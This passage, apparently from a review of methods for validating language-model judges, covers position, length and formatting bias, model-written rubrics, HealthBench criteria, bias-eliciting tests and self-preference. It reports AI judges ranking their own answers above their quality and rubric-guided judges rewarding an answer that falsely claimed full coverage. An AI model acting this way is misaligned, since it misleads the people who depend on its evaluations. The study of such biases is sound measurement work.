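The paper goes too far in concluding that a certain proportion of faulty labels leaves the significance of a ranking unaffected. K does not appear in the formula, but faulty questions multiply the expected gap by 1 − K, so an evaluator needs more questions to detect the same difference.

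The formula also assumes that both models match wrong keys equally often, which fails when one of them wrote the keys, since wrong keys are a major source of self-bias. Suppose two models are each 70% accurate on sound questions, and 7.5% of the keys are wrong. If the model that wrote the keys matches 60% of the wrong ones and the other matches 10%, their expected scores are 69.25% and 65.5%. On 1,000 questions that gives z = 1.79, so under the formula the writer's lead would usually be significant at the 5% level, even though the models are equally good.

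### When two benchmarks rank models alike

Benchmark agreement testing runs the same models on a new benchmark and an established one, then compares the results. Across 21 models, the correlation between scores on BenchMaker's tests and on human-made ones was 0.931 for mathematics, 0.969 for language understanding and 0.946 for common sense. The average rank correlation was 0.967. *Benchmark^2* (2026) averages the Kendall's tau between a benchmark and each of the others in its field, and treats anything above 0.7 as high.

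The choice of models affects these figures. BenchMaker's 21 models ranged from Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3, and many tests would put those two in the same order. *STRABLE* (2026) proves that for two large benchmarks, how fast their rankings converge depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. A developer choosing between two close rivals should therefore look at agreement on similarly close pairs. *EvalBuilder* (2026) separates pairs of models that were visible during construction from pairs with at least one new model, because a benchmark may reproduce a familiar ranking but fail to rank new models correctly.

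A high correlation can also hide faulty or missing content. An older generation method in the BenchMaker study scored only 0.638 for the correctness of its answer keys in mathematics, yet its results had a correlation of 0.747 with MATH. Strong models tend to be better at most things, so a mathematics test with no geometry could rank models almost exactly as a full test would, but miss one that is unusually bad at geometry. Scores can also be far off even when the ranking is right. The generated DROP questions kept the original order of the five models but raised every score by 17 to 24 points.

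Evaluators can check that a benchmark ranks models differently from tests of other skills. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings across dozens of benchmarks, including those meant to measure the same concept and those meant to measure different ones. If a generated test of negation ranks models in the same order as an arithmetic test, its agreement with CondaQA is weak evidence that it measures negation. Evaluators should also list the topics and kinds of reasoning in the human-made test and see which ones the generated test lacks.

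### What model-written rubrics leave out

Rubrics can have the same gaps. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured the effect on 1,147 pairs of answers for which human preferences were known. They selected difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each task from the instruction alone. Judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human one. These are the results for four of the seven judges:

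| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics per task and 46.8% with 32.

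The model-written rubrics often missed implicit requirements in the instructions. One user asked for code to convert every database query from SQL to MongoDB, which is not realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge this and say which queries it covers. The model's rubric required particular software libraries, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query. Another user asked how much 120,000 would grow in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded a calculation that used an invented rate.

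The gap was largest in safety tasks. Judges using their own rubrics chose correctly 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using human rubrics, which state when a model should refuse.

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria "hallucinations", although a criterion the annotators did not think of may still be reasonable. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that model-written rubrics share little wording with human ones unless the model sees examples, and only moderately resemble them in meaning. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a single model writes fairly consistent rubrics, but different models write different ones, so a ranking may depend on which model wrote the rubric, even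 without self-preference in judging.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical notes, reports more favourable results. Twenty clinicians wrote two rubrics for each of 823 cases, and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and o3's about $0.02. A language model then used the rubrics to score notes from seven versions of Hyperscribe, a system that turns recorded consultations into chart entries.

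For the first four versions, two clinicians' rubrics ranked the notes more similarly (median Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than a clinician's and o3's did (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three, the medians were 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and o3. Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to better notes, which bunched near the maximum score and became harder to rank, and partly to improvement in the model's rubrics. The second explanation is doubtful, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and only the notes had changed.

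The task also suited the model because its prompt asked only whether a note recorded the consultation faithfully, while clinicians could also consider safety and whether the clinical actions were appropriate. Shah and colleagues point out that two rubrics can produce identical rankings while emphasising different aspects of care. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.

### Physician-written criteria in HealthBench

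Experts supply the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, and a model only applies them. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked across 60 countries. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes something an answer should or should not contain and carries positive or negative points. GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

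OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' and got a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 answers and got 0.707. Physicians do not fully agree with one another either. On 52 cases from the same data, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found agreement of 0.728 between physicians, compared with 0.667 to 0.674 between its model graders and physicians.

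That check covers only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. About 85% of the criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* took from HealthBench each applied to only one conversation, and the grader may be better or worse at scoring those.

Expert criteria also miss errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers by o3 to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one medical error into each copy, such as a wrong dose. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The team then scored both versions and calculated

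AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A value of 1 means that the original always scores higher under the rubric, and 0.5 means that the rubric doesn't distinguish between the two. HealthBench reached only 0.599. A rubric that penalised one error in five and scored all the other pairs as ties would get about the same value. Ties were the most common outcome with all three graders the team tried.

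Physicians had often anticipated errors such as telling a patient with urgent symptoms to wait, but they could not list every wrong dose or blood-pressure threshold that an answer might contain. For example, a rubric for a headache question may reward advice to rest but have no criterion for the paracetamol dose.

Reviewing a rubric one criterion at a time will not reveal such omissions. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses model-written criteria, which two physicians approved with high agreement (0.89 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure like kappa). In tests by Farrow and colleagues, its rubrics still separated original from altered answers less well than HealthBench's did. A more useful check is to plant known errors in good answers and see whether the score falls.

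Checking each claim against web searches caught many of the errors that rubrics missed. In 380 pairs with tied scores, the search-based checker picked out the planted error as a claim to verify 88.7% of the time and rejected it in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors overall. But it also rejected claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

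### Model-written safety tests

Models also write tests of unwanted behaviour. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) helped to establish the practice and included tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such tests need questions that bring out the behaviour without being contrived.

In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) describe building CAB, a test of bias by sex, race and religion. Simple prompting produced questions that repeated the same topics, sounded unrealistic or brought out no bias. Other questions led the judge to report bias that wasn't there.

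In the final system, GPT-5 mini writes a question in versions that differ only in the group they mention. A target model answers each version three times, and GPT-5 mini compares the answers. It scores bias, relevance (whether the group ought to affect the answer) and acknowledgement (whether the answer openly discusses the bias) from 1 to 5, and refusal from 0 to 1. The system combines these as

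fitness = bias × (1 − relevance/5) × (1 − acknowledgement/5) × (1 − refusal/2)

The method keeps questions with a fitness score above 1.8 and tries to improve or replace the rest. An answer with a bias score of 4 and the lowest values for everything else has a fitness of 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56, so its question stays. If the answer openly discusses the bias and scores 4 for acknowledgement, fitness falls to 0.64, and the method tries to improve or replace the question.

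One of the resulting questions asks for an email about dividing a start-up's shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the user when the user was male and an equal split when the user was female.

A search like this can also favour questions that rank highly because of the judge's mistakes. The authors therefore read all of the roughly 750 candidates and removed those that were malformed, repetitive, irrelevant to the attribute or openly asked for different treatment, which left 405. When Claude Sonnet 4 rescored the answers about sex, its scores differed little from GPT-5 mini's.

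CAB's scores do not show how often bias occurs in ordinary use, because its search looks for questions that provoke bias. The results also depend on wording, since average fitness scores fell by about 40% when names replaced explicit mentions of a group.

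## Consistency, order effects and agreement with people

Even with a sound question and a good rubric, a judge's verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as the order or length of the answers. An evaluator can test for many of these effects without human labels by changing one feature and running the judge again.

### The swap test

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. To measure it, evaluators ask for every pairwise verdict twice. For the two condolence messages, the test works like this:

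1. The evaluator shows the judge message A first and message B second, and notes which message wins.
2. In a new conversation, the evaluator shows B first and A second, and changes nothing else.
3. If the same message wins both times, it counts as the winner. If not, the evaluator records a tie.
4. Over all pairs, the evaluator counts how often the verdict changed and which position gained.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of messages in both orders and never declares a tie. It picks the same message both times in 80 pairs, whichever comes first in 16, and whichever comes second in 4. Its flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, is 20%. The first position wins 80 + 32 = 112 of the 200 verdicts, or 56%, so the position bias is 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06. If the 20 flips had been split evenly between the two positions, the bias would be zero, but the judge would still be unreliable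 on a fifth of the pairs.

Zheng and colleagues proposed counting a verdict as a tie if it changes when the two answers are swapped. In their 2023 test, the judges compared two similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases, but in only 11.2% after the team renamed the assistants in the prompt, because much of its bias was towards the name "Assistant A".

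Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Choosing one order at random for each pair avoids the extra judgments and balances the advantage of position over a large benchmark, but it leaves individual verdicts unreliable.

### Twenty-one judges compared

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, labeled with the answer people preferred; 350 items from JudgeBench, labeled with the correct answer; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. All three benchmarks are in English.

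Every judge gave one verdict per item for comparison with the labels, and judged MT-Bench in both orders for the bias measurements. Seventeen judges also repeated MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times. These are the results for seven of them:

| Judge | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Test-retest reliability (MT-Bench) | Flip rate, MT-Bench → JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench → JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
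| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% → 36.7% | 0.406 → 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% → 21.9% | 0.437 → 0.578 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% → 10.5% | 0.457 → 0.606 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.954 | 7.7% → 25.3% | 0.465 → 0.283 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% → 2.0% | 0.511 → 0.841 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 18.1% → 15.6% | 0.430 → 0.715 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% → 2.2% | 0.489 → 0.875 |

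Position bias across all 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, so it almost always repeated its verdicts, even those that depended on the order of the answers.

MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict after a swap almost as often as Qwen did, but its position bias was only 0.020 because the changes mostly cancelled out. Measuring position bias alone would therefore miss this inconsistency. Some of the changes were probably random, since its verdicts were also less consistent when the input stayed the same.

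The published bias figures are hard to convert into a share of verdicts. If a judge never declares a tie, its position bias can be at most half its flip rate, as in the example above. Qwen's position bias of 0.192 is more than half its flip rate of 18.9%, possibly because of how the calculation treats ties.

Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in the reasoning models, to keep the judges comparable and to leave room for the verdict in the output. They had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini did. Because they suppressed reasoning, the result is little evidence of whether reasoning helps.

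Most judges were less consistent on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and average test-retest reliability fell from 0.944 to 0.913. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, flipped less often on JudgeBench.

The ranking of the judges by kappa also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3rd to 13th, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. The MT-Bench ranks mean little because all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, while on JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. A developer who needs a judge for factual or mathematical answers would therefore learn much more from JudgeBench.

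### Order effects on close pairs

Position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on 1,858 very close pairs. Each pair contains the design of a published machine-learning experiment and a copy with one added flaw, such as more tuning for one method than for the others. The edit typically changes about 2% of the text. The model has to choose the sounder design, with each pair shown in both orders.

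Claude Opus 4.6, which had almost no position bias on MT-Bench, was right in about 66% of single presentations but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A pair it gets right in only one order counts as half in the first figure and not at all in the second. It must therefore have changed its choice when the order was swapped on about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of the pairs, which the swap rule would count as ties.

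Models that chose correctly in only one order usually did so when the design without the planted flaw came first. In 92% of such cases, Opus 4.6's explanation of its correct choice identified the flaw, so these were mostly not lucky guesses. One model called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag in one order and praised it in the other.

These figures overstate the problem for ordinary comparisons, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders. The newer Opus 5 did much better, choosing correctly in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. More reasoning raised the accuracy of every model whose reasoning effort the team could adjust, though with diminishing gains. Asking a small model to reason first may not help. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tested choices between options rather than judgments of answers, this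 instruction increased the position bias of four small models and reversed its direction in one of them.

Scoring each answer separately avoids order effects, but Ebadian and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 4 to 19 percentage points. Without the other version for comparison, the models often missed the flaw.

The favoured position also varies, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed bonus from whichever answer comes first. In a test on news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second in both orders 68 times and the first 38 times.

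### What 85% agreement means

Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about 1/3 because MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie). But the formula for kappa gives a much higher value:

(0.85 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.775

Even if chance agreement were 1/2, as it is with two equally common labels, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kappa would be 0.48 only if chance agreement were 0.71, which is impossible with three equally common labels.

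Ties are the missing part of the explanation. The raw agreement figure leaves out every item that people called a tie, while kappa appears to use all three labels. Zheng and colleagues' results support this reading. They report 66% agreement for GPT-4 with ties included, and correcting that for chance agreement of 1/3 gives (0.66 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.49.

The same calculation can split the gap between raw agreement and kappa for a single judge. Claude Opus 4.6 had a raw agreement of 0.848 and a kappa of 0.489. If chance agreement is 1/3, that kappa corresponds to an agreement of 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.489 = 0.659 with ties included. About 19 points of the 36-point gap then come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, correcting for chance explains nearly all of the gap. Opus's raw agreement of 0.943 gives a kappa of 0.886 if chance agreement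 is 1/2, and the paper reports 0.879.

The 85% measures how often a judge picks the right winner when people prefer one answer, while the kappa of 0.48 also reflects how well it recognises answers that people consider equally good. That kappa doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad, since people often disagree about the same answers. Evaluators who report agreement should state whether it includes ties.

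### Length and formatting

In 2023, length could easily sway judges. Zheng and colleagues took answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, making them longer but no more informative. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. AlpacaEval, a popular early benchmark that used a GPT-4 judge, had a similar problem, and in 2024 its developers introduced "length-controlled" win rates, which adjust the results for length after the judging. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews this work. Judges have also given high scores to answers with no merit, according to the title of a study cited in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026).

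Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in newer judges. All 21 correlations between the difference in answer length and the verdict were below 0.011. But they used only one prompt template, and they caution against applying the result to other rubrics and tasks. Their measure also doesn't hold quality constant, so a preference for length could be hidden if the longer answers were often worse.

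Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a more controlled test and got a different result. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a neutral judge should have declared a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A second set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple system for adding headings, bullet points and bold text. Five judges appear in both studies:

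| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length | Soumik: preference for longer answers | Soumik: preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five models preferred longer answers, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. All five chose a complete answer over a cut-off version at least 88% of the time, so none simply rewarded or punished length.

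Formatting affected four of the judges more than length did, but for Llama the two effects were about equal. Two people who checked 30 of the formatting pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the difference is large enough to matter. A developer comparing a model that writes plain paragraphs with one that uses bullet points should convert their answers to the same format before judging.

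Soumik also reports that position bias has become negligible, at 0.04 or less, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' judges passed the same test and still showed strong position bias on answers that were similar but not identical.

Prompts can improve agreement with people. Soumik combined a position swap with a five-criterion rubric and step-by-step analysis. On MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, to 71.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less, and their gains could be due to chance. The method records a tie when the verdict changes after the swap, so part of the improvement may come from matching more of the human ties.

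### Repeated runs

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Norman and colleagues set it to 0, which removes most of the randomness and helps to explain their high test-retest figures.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on each item with random sampling left on. On MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of items. The models were more consistent when they decided whether a summary contradicted its source, with alphas from 0.326 to 0.788.

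On that summary task, the team also compared single runs, a majority vote over three runs, and one run without randomness. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries:

| Judge | Single run, average | Majority of three | No randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
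| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing the randomness hurts performance, but the losses are at most 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. Voting improved performance by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of a judge adds little when the runs make the same mistakes. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) gives a formula for correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.7, the same majority is right only about 70.4% of the time. The paper reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated votes by MiniMax models on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks appealing. For Qwen3 models the correlations were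 0.94 to 0.97, and going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Evaluators should therefore measure how often judges make the same mistakes before paying for a larger panel.

### The grading scale

Single-answer scoring also requires choosing the range of the scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale. If the range made no difference, an item scored 4 out of 5 would get 8 out of 10.

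The team used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to compare the average human score with the average model score. Unlike rank correlation, the ICC falls if a judge scores every answer too high. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

The advantage of the 0–5 scale is modest and doesn't hold everywhere. On MT-Bench, 0–10 did best (0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0–5), and on a sentence-similarity test, 0–100 did. With only 25 items from each benchmark, some of these differences may be chance. The human raters could also have contributed to the poor result for 0–10, because the men among them agreed less with one another on that scale. The models ran without reasoning.

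Individual models were also less consistent across scales on open-ended tasks. After the team converted all scores to the same range, the intraclass correlation between a model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.740 on MT-Bench, compared with about 0.95 on a test of toxic language. Scores from two studies that used different scales may therefore not be comparable, even if both used the same judge.

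### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool, released by the research organisation RAND, that runs many of these checks on a chosen judge. A language model changes benchmark answers in controlled ways. Some changes should not affect the score, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or making an answer longer or shorter while keeping its content. Others should change the score, such as rewriting an acceptable answer so that it breaks the rubric. A second model checks the changes, and a person can accept, edit or reject them. The tool also gives the judge unchanged copies of answers to see whether the score stays the same.

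The team tried four judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench test for harmful answers, PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm contains records of AI agents responding to harmful requests. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected score, averaged over the tests:

| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8% | 73.9% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
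| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 62.3% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 69.4% | 60.5% | 37.3% | 81.3% |

No judge was reliable throughout. Llama was the cheapest judge and did best or nearly best everywhere. Judges also differed in how often they rejected acceptable records and how often they missed violations. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 15 of 16 acceptable records but only 11 of 16 with a planted violation, while Gemini recognised 12 of the acceptable records and 14 of the violations. Opus's errors would be more dangerous in a safety test because it missed more violations.

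Most tests used only ten items, so a single item could change a score by ten points. The essay scores are low partly because a 4 counts as wrong when the expected score is 5.

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disturb judges more than wording changes do. Their essay results don't show this clearly. On average, the judges gave the expected score for 37.5% of unchanged copies and for 35.0% to 52.5% of reformatted ones, so most of the errors were there before the layout changed. On HarmBench, the figures were 68.2% for unchanged copies and 50.0% to 61.7% for reformatted ones, which is better evidence of a formatting effect. Evaluators using the tool should compare each test with the result for unchanged copies.

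The changes also need checking. People had to edit 14 of the 16 AgentHarm records with planted violations, mainly because the model that wrote them tended to avoid producing harmful content.

### A minimum set of checks

Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a five-step protocol for validating a judge before use:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
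2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses disabled so that the model produces each verdict afresh.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

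The protocol would have caught Qwen 3 8B, but MiniMax M2.7 would have passed the position check with a flip rate of 18.1%. Evaluators should therefore also report the flip rate, and repeat the test at the temperature they plan to use, because a judge that is stable at 0 may vary a lot at a higher temperature. The protocol has no test for formatting or for the grading scale, and its authors suggest giving length less attention. Soumik's results are a good reason to keep testing both length and formatting, at least when the models being compared write in different styles.

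## Judges that prefer their own and related models' answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards answers from related models, such as two versions of GPT. In the translation tests described earlier, models seemed to gain more from judging the answers than from writing the test. But a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so counting how often a judge picks its own answers does not measure bias.

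### A high win rate without bias

Suppose models A and B each write 100 condolence messages, and A then judges the pairs without being told which model wrote which message. A chooses its own message in 70 pairs. Bereaved readers also prefer A's message in 70 pairs, so A has not overrated its own messages overall. Comparing A's choices with an even split instead would make A look biased.

The judge and the readers still disagree about some pairs:

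| | A chooses its own message | A chooses B's message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers prefer A's message | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Readers prefer B's message | 7 | 23 | 30 |

In the 30 pairs where readers preferred B's message, A wrongly chooses its own 7 times, or 23%. In the 70 pairs where readers preferred A's message, it wrongly chooses B's 7 times, or 10%. The higher error rate in the first group may not be self-preference, because A might make as many mistakes on those pairs whoever wrote the weaker message. A researcher can test this by replacing A's message in each of the 30 pairs with one by a third model, C, that readers also liked less than B's. If A chooses C's message 7 times too, it shows no extra preference for its own.

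### Early experiments on self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summary alongside one by another model or a person, and asked either which was better or which it had written.

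GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For any two models tested, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one was overrating its own. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a trained version recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them.

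Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also had no human ratings of the same pairs, so they could not tell how much of the preference reflected better summaries.

### Votes for other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used the control from the condolence example. They measured the probability that a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse than a reference model's. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the reference, and measured again. On the knowledge test MMLU, for example, the probability that Qwen2.5-72B voted for a wrong answer was 62.0% when the answer was its own and 42.7% when it was another model's. Only the 19.3-point difference counts as self-preference.

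The paper attributes 89.6% of previously measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on questions they had got wrong. This figure is the simple average of the reductions across 50 combinations of model and task, and the arithmetic matches the published results. Across these combinations, judges gave their own inferior answers an average chance of 39%, compared with 34% for other models' inferior answers.

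The average excludes four combinations that repeated the 2024 news experiments. In those four, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior.

Some judges still had a clear bias, but the 89.6% is an average, and other judges offset them by voting for their own wrong answers less often than for other models'. The remaining bias was larger in larger models. On MMLU, it rose steadily from 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 19.3 for the largest, although the largest had only 50 wrong answers to test.

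Attributing the mistakes to uncertainty is also partly an interpretation. The control shows that which model wrote the answer made little difference to most of the mistakes, but it doesn't show why the judges made them. The judges' votes were about as uncertain on other models' wrong answers as on their own, which fits the uncertainty explanation. The judges were mostly open models from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

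### One answer ranked by eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care. Eight models answered each question, and all eight then ranked the anonymous answers from 1 (best) to 8. The main measure holds the answer fixed and changes the judge:

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

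A positive number means that a model ranks its answer higher than the other judges rank the same answer. The middle columns below follow from the published win rates and biases:

| Model | Own-answer win rate | Average rank from itself | Average rank from others | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.44 | 3.66 | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.74 | 4.68 | +2.94 |
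| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.84 | 4.08 | +1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.81 | 4.46 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.02 | 4.70 | +0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.89 | 6.62 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.68 | 7.00 | +0.32 |

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Win rates would have given a different picture. Opus has the highest win rate, but the other judges also ranked its answers near the top. Their average rank for its answers was 2.01, so Opus could raise them by at most 1.01 places, and its bias was close to that limit. The Qwen models rarely ranked themselves ahead of a competitor, but they still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

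As in the translation study, the other judges' biases distort the measure. With biases of this size, a perfectly fair judge would appear to favour itself by about 0.15 places.

The bias did not depend on the rubric, averaging 1.26 places on 100 questions without one. It was smaller in simulated patient consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly change with conversation length.

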